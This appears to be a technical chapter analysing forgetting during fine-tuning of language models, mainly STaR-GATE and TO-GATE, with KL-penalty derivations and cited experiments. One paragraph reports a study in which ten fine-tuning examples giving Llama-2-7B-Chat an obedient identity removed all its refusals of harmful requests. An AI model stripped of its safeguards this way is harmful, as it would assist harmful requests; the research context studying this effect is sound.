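*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) presents a general version of this idea. It argues that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. A skill can then seem to disappear because the model has inferred the wrong task. Palit and colleagues cite the paper as finding that a different prompt can recover lost capabilities.

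*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test. The researchers taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half returned to nearly 100% when they did this early in the training on new people, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts.

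Another of their experiments concerns whether a model refuses or complies with harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. After fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it a new, completely obedient identity, it refused none of them. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals then returned its safety score to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch what counts as harmful, so it had evidently kept that knowledge and stopped acting on it.

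*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this kind of apparent loss mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. If so, the loss would be easy to cause and also easy to reverse, since it would be enough to get the model past those tokens.

Palit and colleagues found a slower erosion of individual facts alongside the common shift. They tried to separate the two in OLMo 2 1B by removing the strongest direction from each matrix of weight changes. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The erosion remained and grew as training went on. Training could likewise have greatly changed what the Questioner tends to do and slightly reduced its skill.

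Researchers would learn more from writing the start of an answer for the questions-only model if they also had the original model continue from the same words. A neutral opening such as "Here are some suggestions" commits both models to answering without supplying any advice. If a judge who saw only the two continuations preferred each model's about equally often, the questions-only model would still be able to answer as well as the original. It would have lost some of that ability if the judge usually preferred the original model's continuations.

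The researchers could also use the same models to make a finer measurement that needs no judge. The original model would write an answer to each conversation, and the researchers would compute the probability of each token in that answer under both models. Suppose the answer's log probability is eight nats lower under the new model. If seven of those nats are lost on the first five tokens, training has mainly made the model less likely to start an answer. If the loss is spread across several hundred tokens, the model has become worse at writing answers.

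A third check would be to fine-tune the new model on ten answers to unrelated requests, such as questions about wine or car leases. These answers can't teach the model how to prepare someone for a research interview, so if it then gave Zara sound advice, it must already have been able to do so. Evidence from other models makes this the more likely outcome, but nobody appears to have run any of these tests on a model trained only to ask questions.

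## Keeping the answers close to those of the previous model

To keep the model answering, the full version of STaR-GATE adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the new model's answers move away from those of the previous round's model. Andukuri and colleagues implemented this by ending every training conversation with an answer that the previous model had written.

### A penalty that leaves questions free

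The penalty is

KL( p_previous(r | task, conversation) || p_new(r | task, conversation) )

The task is the user's request, and the conversation is the series of questions and replies that followed it. r is the message the model sends once the interview is over. p_previous is the probability of that message under the previous round's model, whose weights are now frozen, and p_new is its probability under the model in training. In the first round, the previous model is the original mistral-7b-instruct. The previous model's distribution comes first, so the average is over what that model would write. This order matters when answers start to disappear. Training maximises the objective J, so the penalty is subtracted.

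Questions appear in this formula only as part of the conversation, to the right of the bar. The formula does not include the new model's probability of asking a particular question during the interview. Training can therefore change the questions without adding to the penalty, while any change in what the model writes after the last reply adds to it.

The penalty can prevent collapse onto questions only if r ranges over everything the model might write at that point, including another question. Suppose the previous model answers Zara with probability 0.95 and asks again with probability 0.05, while the new model answers with probability 0.01 and asks with probability 0.99. The wording of each act has not changed. Over all messages, the penalty is

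0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.01) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.99) = 4.33 − 0.15 = 4.18 nats

If r covered only answers, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, the two models would have identical distributions, so the penalty would be zero even though the new model had practically stopped answering.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses "mass forgetting" to mean that the share of an old kind of output falls to zero, and "old-component drift" to mean that outputs of that kind change. A model that now only asks questions and no longer answers them has undergone mass forgetting of answers.

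### From a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning

The penalty has a simpler equivalent. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(previous || new) = Σ p_previous(r) × ln p_previous(r) − Σ p_previous(r) × ln p_new(r)

The first sum is minus the entropy of the previous model's distribution, a measure of how spread out its messages are. That model is frozen, so the sum is a constant and has no effect on training. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy:

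−E[ ln p_new(r | task, conversation) ], where r is a sample from the previous model

Minimising the KL divergence is therefore the same as minimising this average, which is the SFT loss on answers from the previous model. The trainer can use the same kind of loss as before and needs only new data.

In the earlier KL example with two acts, the old policy answered with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.5. The cross-entropy is 0.693 nats and the old policy's entropy is 0.325 nats. The difference matches the 0.368 nats found before. The loss would still be 0.325 if the new policy matched the old one exactly, so a loss well above zero on sampled answers doesn't mean that the new model differs from the old one.

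In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same identity to analyse a method that closely resembles STaR-GATE's. Before training a model on a new task, they sample its responses to some prompts from earlier tasks, keep the best and mix them into the new training data. They show that plain SFT on those responses pulls the model back towards its previous distribution, restricted to the responses that passed the filter.

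In STaR-GATE, the answers join the data after the selection of conversations. The researchers have the previous model write a final response to each winning conversation, append it, and fine-tune the original model on questions and response together. For a conversation of K turns, the loss is

L = −Σ ln p(question k | task, earlier questions and replies) − ln p(answer | task, all K questions and replies)

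The sum over questions is the entire loss of the questions-only version. The final term stands in for the penalty. It has no coefficient, so its weight depends largely on the length of the messages. In Zara's successful conversation, the question has 50 words and the answer about 300. If this were a training example and each word counted equally, the answer would supply about six-sevenths of the terms in the loss, which is a large share for something the paper describes as regularisation.

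The description fits the first round best. In that round, the answers come from the original model, which is also the model being trained, so the extra term keeps it near its starting point. In the second round, training starts again from the original weights, but the answers come from a model that has already had one round of training, so the extra term pulls the original model towards that newer model's answers.

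Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis shows why adding answers to the data changes the outcome. Let β be the share of its output that a model gives to the old behaviour. If training uses only examples of the new behaviour, the loss contains the term

−ln(1 − β)

which is lowest at β = 0. Training drives the old behaviour out even when the model can still produce it perfectly. If a fraction λ of the examples show the old behaviour, the term becomes

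−λ × ln β − (1 − λ) × ln(1 − β)

Setting its derivative to zero gives β = λ, so the model keeps the old behaviour in the same proportion as the data.

The interviews in STaR-GATE have two questions on average, and the full method adds one answer to each, so roughly a third of the messages the model trains on are answers. The selection may favour longer conversations, which would bring the share closer to a quarter. A language model can use the history and the prompt to distinguish the middle of an interview from the end. Every example after a finished interview in the full data is an answer, so the model can learn to answer there almost every time. A model that couldn't make this distinction would learn to answer about a third of the time in both places, and the questions-only data would teach it never to answer.

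### One greedy answer per conversation

The derivation requires answers sampled in proportion to the previous model's probabilities. Andukuri and colleagues instead took a single answer at temperature 0. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities of the next token. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the same conversation always gets the same answer.

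Training only on the previous model's greedy answer doesn't preserve that model's distribution. Suppose the previous model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The greedy data contain only the first. If training raises its probability to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.06 and 0.04, the loss on the greedy answer falls from 0.69 to 0.11, while the KL divergence from the previous model rises from 0 to 0.51. The loss is lowest when the new model always gives the first answer, but the divergence is then infinite.

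Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, used a similar shortcut to train small translation networks on the output of a larger one, and they measured how much it narrowed the distribution. For English to German, the large network assigned an average of 1.3% of its total probability to its own greedy translation. A small network trained on human translations assigned 0.9% to its own. After training on the large network's best translation of each sentence, it assigned 16.9%. It predicted human translations less well than before, but its greedy translations improved from 14.7 to 18.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

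Kim and Rush also trained a network to match the larger one's probabilities for each next word. This kept the distribution about as broad as before, with 1.0% of the probability on the greedy translation, but the BLEU score reached only 15.4.

The win-rate test in STaR-GATE could not have detected such a loss of variety, because in that test, too, the models write their final responses at temperature 0. A user might notice the loss when asking for a second version of the same advice.

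The shortcut could even help with the choice between asking and answering. If the previous model's greedy message is an answer, training on it pushes the probability of answering towards 1, as it should be once the user has replied in full. But greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so it can pick the less likely act. Suppose the previous model answers with probability 0.6, split equally among three opening words, and asks with probability 0.4, always with the same opening word. The question's opening word is then the most likely, at 0.4 against 0.2 for each of the others. The greedy message would therefore be a question, and the next model would be trained on it as though it were an answer.

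The published algorithm does not check that the appended message is an answer. The model's responses improved, which suggests that the algorithm seldom appended anything else. A trainer could still add a check and sample at temperature 1, which would give an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy from the same number of answers. The sampled answers would probably be somewhat worse than the greedy ones.

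### How much the added answers helped

Four versions of the experiment differ in what followed the questions in training, or in which model wrote the response for the judge.

| Answers in the training data | Model that writes the tested response | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model's | Trained model | 72% after two rounds |
| None | Trained model | Falls over the rounds |
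| GPT-4's gold responses | Trained model | Falls at first, then settles at 50% |
| The previous model's | Original model | 57% after two rounds, 50% after three |

With 300 comparisons, the standard error of a 72% win rate is the square root of 0.72 × 0.28 / 300, or 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 67% to 77%. The interval for the 57% figure runs from about 51% to 63%.

These intervals are too narrow, because they treat the comparisons as independent when all of them involve the same ten test personas. If the true win rate differed between personas with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the choice of ten personas would contribute a standard error of 3.2 points. The total standard error would then be 4.1 points for the 72% result and 4.3 points for the 57% result. The 72% result would still be far above chance, but the 57% result would no longer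 be clearly different from 50%. Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs.

The first two rows of the table are most directly comparable in the first round, when both versions learn from conversations that the original model generated, selected by the same score. The appended answer is then the only planned difference. In later rounds, each version generates its own conversations, so the quality of the questions may also differ.

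Any gain in the last row has to come from better questions rather than better answers. The gain was 7 points after two rounds, and there was no gain after three. Letting the trained model write the response as well added another 15 points after two rounds, with a standard error of about 4.

The model must have carried something over from the training conversations to new ones to produce those 15 points. A penalty that only held the answers in place could not have produced them. Neither could a first round that only made the original model's greedy answers more probable, because the trained model would then have written those same answers at temperature 0. The selection of interviews may explain the difference. Each training answer follows the most informative of ten interviews, so these answers may contain more personal detail than usual, and the model may have learned to include such detail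 in general.

Having the original model ask the questions and the trained model write the response would help to test this, but the paper doesn't report that combination. A high win rate would mean that the trained model had become better at answering in general, while a low one would mean that its answers improved only when it had material from its own questions.

The full method also worked when other models played the user, though less well. The win rate was 65% after two rounds with mistral-7b-instruct as the Roleplayer, and it peaked at 62% after one round with gemma-7b-instruct. The single round on llama3-8b-instruct gave 66% with gold responses from GPT-4 and 65% when Llama wrote them itself, so the method doesn't seem to need a much stronger model as the Oracle. These runs had no questions-only version, so they don't show how much of the result depends on the added answers.

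### Why gold responses did worse

The researchers also tried ending each selected conversation with a gold response from GPT-4, a much stronger model than the Questioner, instead of the Questioner's own answer. The model kept writing answers, but after an initial fall its win rate settled at 50%, no better than the original model's.

Zara tells this version of the model about her work in astrophysics, the Andes, her home town in Croatia and her sailing. Its response uses some of this and gives ordinary advice about researching the company. But it also tells her to write a good CV "since you're a writer" and to practise her interview answers with "your pet python, Nimbus", although she is not a writer and has no python.

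Because the Oracle writes from the persona, a gold response can mention facts that never came up in the interview, such as Zara's enigmatic letters. A model trained on such responses must assign probability to details it has no evidence for. Suppose that in 20% of training conversations, the gold response mentions a pet that the user has not mentioned. A model then minimises its loss by mentioning a pet unprompted 20% of the time, with a name typical of the training data. This is the best prediction of what the Oracle would write, but it gives bad advice to a user who has no pet.

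The design of the dataset may have made this worse. A striking detail from one persona could appear in as many as 250 gold responses, one for each request. Nimbus may be such a detail, or the model may have made up a similar one.

The previous model's answers don't have this problem, because it has seen only the conversation. It can still make things up, but the training data don't systematically reward knowing facts that the user has not given. Comparison with the gold-response version therefore separates two effects of adding answers. Answers from either source apparently kept the model answering, judging by its response to Zara, but only those based on the conversation improved its responses.

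The gold version's questions were not the problem, since its gold log probability was slightly higher than the full method's. As with the questions-only version, this measure did not reveal that the responses had failed to improve.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that a model's own answers also worked better than gold answers for newer models, in a setting where the gold answers contained no hidden facts. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks in turn, including summarising meetings, completing code and answering science questions. They measured forgetting as the average change in the score on each earlier task from the end of training on that task to the end of the whole sequence. In one comparison, they mixed old examples into each new task, equal to 1% of the new data. Qwen2.5-7B's scores fell by an average of 13.9 points with no old examples, 4.3 points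 when the old examples had the dataset's gold answers, and 2.3 points when they had the model's own best answers. The order was the same for the other two models.

The filter made a large difference. With ten times as many old examples, the average change was −0.7 points with the model's best answers, −1.4 with gold answers and −3.5 with the model's worst answers. A model's own answers were therefore better than gold ones only when they were good. STaR-GATE selects the best conversations but uses whatever answer the previous model gives to each. A second filter on the answers might improve its results, for instance by rejecting any response that asks a question or states a fact the user never mentioned.

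### Training answers with a preference loss

TO-GATE, the method that Dou and Liu built on STaR-GATE, gives answers a loss of their own. It learns from the worst conversation of each ten as well as the best, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour one message over another. For a preferred message w and a rejected message l, the loss is

L_DPO = −E[ ln σ( β × ( ln( p(w) / p_ref(w) ) − ln( p(l) / p_ref(l) ) ) ) ]

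Here p is the model in training, p_ref is a frozen reference policy, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. In this formula β is a constant, which Dou and Liu set to 0.1, whereas earlier β meant the share of old behaviour.

The formula comes from an RL objective that also contains a KL penalty, reward − β × KL(p || p_ref), though with the new policy first. The policy that maximises it is

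p(x) = p_ref(x) × exp( reward(x) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β × ln( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β × ln Z. A standard model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that w beats l depend only on the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels and the DPO loss remains.

TO-GATE applies this loss once to the questions, giving L_c, and once to the final answers, giving L_o. It combines them as

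L = L_c / (1 + λ) + λ × L_o / (1 + λ)

In this formula λ is the weight on answers. At λ = 1 the two losses count equally, and at λ = 2 the answers have two-thirds of the weight.

Each round begins with the same interviews and scoring as in STaR-GATE, but the current model answers both the best and the worst conversation. Dou and Liu then run SFT on the best questions and the answer to them, much as in STaR-GATE. The resulting model becomes the reference policy, and training continues with the preference loss. The next round starts from the newly trained model, whereas STaR-GATE goes back to the original weights.

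The preference loss treats the answer that followed the best conversation as preferred and the one that followed the worst as rejected, without directly measuring the quality of either answer. A good answer that follows a poor conversation therefore counts as a bad example. The published formula also conditions both answers on the task alone, although the model wrote them after different conversations.

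The preference loss would not reliably prevent collapse onto questions by itself either, because it depends only on the gap between the two messages. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats and that of the rejected answer by 6. The loss improves from 0.693 to 0.513, although the preferred answer is now about a seventh as likely as before. The lost probability could go to questions. SFT on the best answers directly raises their probability, so this step in TO-GATE plays the same role as the added answers in STaR-GATE.

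These are the win rates against the original Mistral-7B, in per cent, with GPT-4 judging each pair in both orders:

| Method | Trained model's response first | Trained model's response second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 82.00 | 65.67 | 73.83 |
| DPO without SFT | 73.66 | 49.00 | 61.33 |
| TO-GATE | 89.97 | 76.33 | 83.15 |
| TO-GATE without the question loss | 84.66 | 70.33 | 77.50 |
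| TO-GATE without the answer loss | 87.67 | 74.33 | 81.00 |

TO-GATE beats STaR-GATE by 9.3 points on average. If each order had about 300 comparisons, the standard error is at most 3.3 points, so the difference is probably real. On Gemma-7B the gap is only 3.7 points (81.5% against 77.8%), which could be due to chance.

Removing the question loss lowers performance by 5.7 points. Removing the answer loss lowers it by only 2.2, which is less than the sampling error, so the extra loss on answers has little measurable effect. Training on answers may still matter, because every version of TO-GATE in the table includes the SFT step.

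The choice of λ also made little difference. After one round, the average win rate was 77.7% with λ = 1, 78.7% with 2, 77.2% with 3 and 75.6% with 6. Dou and Liu conclude that 2 is the best value and that higher values give the questions too little weight. The figures support this only weakly, since all four are within about three points of one another.

It is also unclear which value of λ produced the main result of 83.15%. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 gives λ = 2, which puts most of the weight on answers. Dou and Liu reported the same result in a 2025 version with λ = 0.33, which puts three-quarters of the weight on questions.

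Even with the separate answer loss, response quality fell behind question quality after the second round, though the questions improved for only one more round. This may be partly due to how the method labels its examples. Once most interviews go well, the best and worst of ten may differ in ways that hardly affect the answer, and the model then learns little about answering from the preference loss.

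### How far the order of the responses moves the scores

Putting the trained model's response first instead of second raised its win rate by 13.6 points for TO-GATE, 16.3 for STaR-GATE and 24.7 for DPO without SFT. This last model clearly beat the original model when its response came first, but roughly tied with it when its response came second.

Comparing the results for the two orders gives an estimate of how many of GPT-4's verdicts depended on the order of the responses. If GPT-4 always chose the first response in those cases, STaR-GATE won 65.7% of pairs in both orders and lost 18.0% in both, and the remaining 16.3% depended on the order. For TO-GATE, the shares are 76.3%, 10.0% and 13.6%. If GPT-4 sometimes chose the second response instead, more verdicts depended on the order than these figures suggest. Averaging the two orders counts each order-dependent pair as half a win, but both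 methods win far more pairs than they lose even without those pairs.

Counting such pairs as half a win seems reasonable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four language models as judges on pairs of responses with a known better one. A judge's original verdict was right 60–69% of the time when its preference stayed the same after the order was changed, but only 47–51% of the time, about chance, when its preference flipped.

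Newer judges have the same weakness to very different degrees. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order of the responses produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is consistent with no overall preference. A correction for one judge would therefore not carry over to another.

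The direction of the effect can apparently change even within one paper. In Dou and Liu's test of different values of λ, the trained model scored higher when its response came second, by 8.8 points at λ = 2. Either GPT-4 favoured the second response in that test or the two columns of results are swapped. The averages would be the same either way.

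## Forward and reverse KL when answers start to disappear

The answers that STaR-GATE adds to its training data keep the forward KL small, because the previous model writes them. RL on language models normally uses the reverse KL, which is averaged over what the new model says. The two are nearly equal for small changes, but they diverge when the new model has almost stopped doing something the old one did, as when it asks questions and almost never answers.

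### The cost of abandoning answers

Suppose that after Zara's full reply the old model answers with probability 0.90 and asks again with probability 0.10. Let q be the new model's probability of answering. If the wording of each act stays the same, the two divergences are

forward: KL(old || new) = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / q) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / (1 − q))

reverse: KL(new || old) = q × ln(q / 0.9) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / 0.1)

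| New probability of answering | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 0.001 | 5.89 | 2.29 |

The reverse KL is larger than the forward KL until the probability of an answer, q, falls to 0.10. Below that, each tenfold drop in q adds about 2.07 nats to the forward KL, which grows without limit because ln(0.9 / q) keeps growing and its weight stays at 0.9. The reverse KL weights the answer term by q, which shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so that term goes to zero. This leaves only the question term, which levels off at ln(1 / 0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

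*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a general form of this ceiling. If the old model gave a set of outputs a total probability of A, then moving all the probability into that set gives a reverse KL of at least −ln A. If the old model asked again only once in a hundred times, the ceiling would be 4.6 nats instead of 2.3. Changes in the wording of the questions would add to that.

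Trainers multiply the divergence by a weight, β, and subtract it from the reward. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with β = 0.001. At that weight, the reverse KL penalty for never answering is at most 0.0023, while a correct solution typically earns a reward of 1. The forward KL penalty would also be small, at 0.0059 when q = 0.001, but it would keep rising as q fell.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

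The formula from which DPO starts, for the policy that maximises reward minus a reverse-KL penalty, takes only a few steps to derive. The objective is

J(new) = Σ new(y) × R(y) − β × KL(new || old)

where y is a message and R(y) its reward. Define a target distribution

target(y) = old(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

with Z chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β × ln(target(y) / old(y)) + β × ln Z. When this replaces R(y) in the objective, the old model's probabilities cancel, leaving

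J(new) = β × ln Z − β × KL(new || target)

Z does not depend on the new model, and the remaining KL divergence is zero only when the new model equals the target. The optimum is therefore new(y) ∝ old(y) × exp(R(y) / β).

With two acts, the optimal odds of answering are the old odds, here 9 to 1, multiplied by exp(−Δ / β), where Δ is the reward advantage of asking. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, also worked out the optimum for a forward-KL penalty:

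new(y) = β × old(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, adding a little probability to any message changes the objective by the same amount, so R(y) + β × old(y) / new(y) equals Λ for every message. Solving for new(y) gives the formula.

With Δ = 0.1, the optimal probabilities of answering are:

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
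|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.009 |

At β = 0.1, the reverse-KL penalty keeps more answers than the forward-KL penalty. As β falls, answers decline exponentially under reverse KL but only roughly in proportion to β under forward KL. At β = 0.001, the forward-KL optimum still answers about once in 110 times, while the reverse-KL optimum practically never answers. Zara would hardly notice the difference, but it might matter for training, because 7% of groups of eight samples from the forward-KL optimum would contain an answer that a corrected reward could reinforce.

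A forward-KL penalty doesn't guarantee that the model will keep answering. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook labels, "mode seeking" for reverse KL and "mass covering" for forward KL, mislead when applied to RL. The labels come from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target. If a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, minimising reverse KL centres it on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both. A flexible enough model can match the target using either direction, so the choice of direction matters less than where the target's probability lies, which depends on β, the rewards and the old model's probabilities.

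The formula also gives the value of β at which the optimum switches from mostly answering to mostly asking. With old odds of 9 to 1, this value is Δ / ln 9, which is 0.046 when the advantage Δ is 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the same calculation in a simulation with two high-reward regions, where the one with the higher reward was less likely under the old policy. The predicted switch was at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

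If asking and answering earn the same reward, the odds stay at 9 to 1 whatever the value of β. Without a penalty, every mixture of the two would be equally good, so even a weak penalty is enough to make the original odds the best choice. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a fault in tasks with several correct solutions, because a correct solution that was rare stays rare, but it is an advantage for a model that answered when it should before this training.

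The penalty also changes how the policy moves during training. In the earlier equation for the odds of asking, the constant advantage Δ becomes Δ − β × S:

d/dt ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2p(1 − p) × (Δ − β × S)

where p is the probability of asking and S is the rise in its log-odds since training began. The movement stops when β × S = Δ, which is the optimum again. By the time p has gone from 0.10 to 0.99, S is 6.8, so a penalty with β = 0.001 has cancelled only 0.0068 of an advantage of 0.1. As Sinha and colleagues put it, the pressure to collapse comes from the expected reward, and KL regularisation "merely opposes this pressure".

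### Non-zero probability and practical collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) nevertheless published a proof that KL regularisation prevents collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to catch them. Both models are trained with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. They prove in an appendix that these terms stop the first model from repeatedly producing the same few errors. The proof starts from the same optimum, with τ in place of β. The old model gives every action some probability, and an exponential is always positive, so every action keeps a positive probability. Juneja, Nathani and Wang conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

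The theorem is correct, but the probability of answering that survives may be far too small to matter. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy in the example answers with probability 0.0004, or about once in 2,450 conversations. Any user would consider that a collapse onto questions, even though it satisfies the theorem.

Juneja and colleagues note that a small τ concentrates the policy on the best actions. In their experiments, τ and the weight on the entropy bonus are both 0.01. At those settings, if two actions start out equally likely and their expected payoffs differ by 1, the optimal policy makes the better one e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as likely as the other.

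GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a policy avoids collapse only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability. Both positions can be true, because theirs concerns how often outputs occur and the other concerns only which outputs remain possible. The stricter standard is the one to use for deciding whether a model will still answer Zara.

GX-Chen and colleagues also showed collapse in a real language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. They used several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

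These runs collapsed further than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a moderate preference for 1 should have stayed moderate. Chance in sampling probably caused the extra collapse, since a number isn't reinforced while it is missing from the samples. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty at common strengths can fail to prevent collapse, but weaker evidence that the optimum alone is the cause.

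Their remedy changes the reward. Among the sampled outputs that score above a threshold, it selects the one with the highest probability under the old model and raises the rewards of the others by β times the difference in log probability. At the new optimum, all these outputs are equally likely. On the number task, most runs with this change kept producing both numbers.

The same change could harm a conversation. If another question to Zara scored above the threshold, the method would make it as likely as a good answer. To prevent this, a trainer would need a threshold that only answers can pass once the user has given enough information.

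### Models that cannot represent the optimum

A small β does not make a model ask too much if the reward favours answering. Suppose an answer to Zara's full reply earns 1 and another question earns 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal odds of answering are 9 × e^10, or nearly 200,000 to one, and the relative probabilities of different answers are the same as in the old model. Dymetman proves that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the optimum approaches the old model restricted to outputs that earn the reward as β approaches zero, with the relative probabilities of those outputs unchanged. He calls this restricted model the filtered model.

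That is the optimum over all possible distributions, but a real network can produce only some of them. If it can't produce the filtered model's distribution, a small β makes the share of rewarded outputs matter more than closeness to the old model. One easy way to raise that share is to repeat a few outputs that reliably earn reward.

Dymetman demonstrates this with an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, and the old model produces a valid one 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it chooses the third symbol without direct access to the first.

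At β = 0.2 this model put 97% of its probability on three sequences, 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. Nearly all its output was valid, but its forward KL from the filtered model eventually rose to about 6.3 nats, whereas a model of the same kind could have achieved 1.0 nats.

But the model with the lowest forward KL produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, hardly more than the old model. It kept the variety of the valid outputs by also keeping many invalid ones. A conversational model with the same limitation might keep all its ways of answering Zara and still ask her another question too often.

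Language models have far more capacity than the model in this toy example, and Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction. But even in the toy example, a model with enough capacity to represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed when training began from the old model with a small β, because it was drawn towards a few valid sequences early on. Starting from a model already trained with a larger β reduced the collapse considerably.

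Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in larger models. RL with automatically checked rewards often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, and models often lose earlier skills. They argue for replacing the reverse KL with other divergences.

### Estimating KL from samples

Trainers estimate the reverse KL from messages that the new model has just written. Researchers call the plain average of ln(new / old) K1. Another estimator, K3, averages

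r − 1 − ln r, where r = old / new

Both give the right value on average. K3 has the advantage that no sample's contribution is ever negative, and it usually varies less.

However, K3 becomes very erratic when answers have almost disappeared. If the old model answers with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.001, and we treat each message as a single outcome, a sampled question contributes 1.40 to K3 and a sampled answer contributes 892. The average is the correct 2.29 nats, but more than 99% of groups of eight contain no answer and so give 1.40, while a group with one answer gives about 113. With K1 the two contributions are 2.30 and −6.80, so the estimate is much steadier.

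An accurate estimate can still produce the wrong update. A trainer can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The second way leaves out the fact that changing the model also changes which messages it samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both estimators in both places, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems:

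| Estimator | Where it enters | Gradient of the reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Full or partial collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but has no effect on average, because the probabilities always sum to one and so the gradients from different samples cancel. Someone training with it would see a sensible KL figure, but the penalty would not protect the answers.

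GRPO popularised putting K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient of this penalty is that of a forward KL, computed token by token along messages written by the new model. It can therefore protect answers only when the new model samples one. Suppose a single token decides between asking and answering. When the new model answers with probability 0.001, a sampled answer gets a push of weight 900 and a sampled question a push of weight 0.1. These pushes are correct on average, but nearly every group of eight samples contains only questions, so the penalty just makes questions slightly more likely. If the old model wrote the samples instead, nine in ten would be answers.

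In these experiments, the correct reverse-KL gradient worked better than the accidental forward one. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored an average of 6% higher than K3 in the loss on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science tests, in relative terms. For Llama, it scored 16% and 4% higher. Both stable versions did better on mathematics with smaller β. The science tests check skills outside the training data, but not whether a model still answers users.

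None of the four versions gives the exact gradient when an older copy of the model writes the samples, as happens in large systems that generate and train in parallel. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reweight the samples to correct for this further error.

### Weak and strong penalties in practice

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two divergences during training, though on mathematics rather than conversation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, an RL algorithm similar to GRPO but without a KL penalty. The reward on training problems kept rising, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam rose and then fell. The training reward and the exam score both depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so a faulty reward cannot explain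 the decline. The model apparently came to rely on ways of solving the training problems that worked less well on new ones.

The researchers resumed training from the best checkpoint, at step 140, and also used it as the reference policy for a reverse-KL penalty. They tried four penalty strengths (β). At 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1, accuracy stayed steady, but the model stopped improving.

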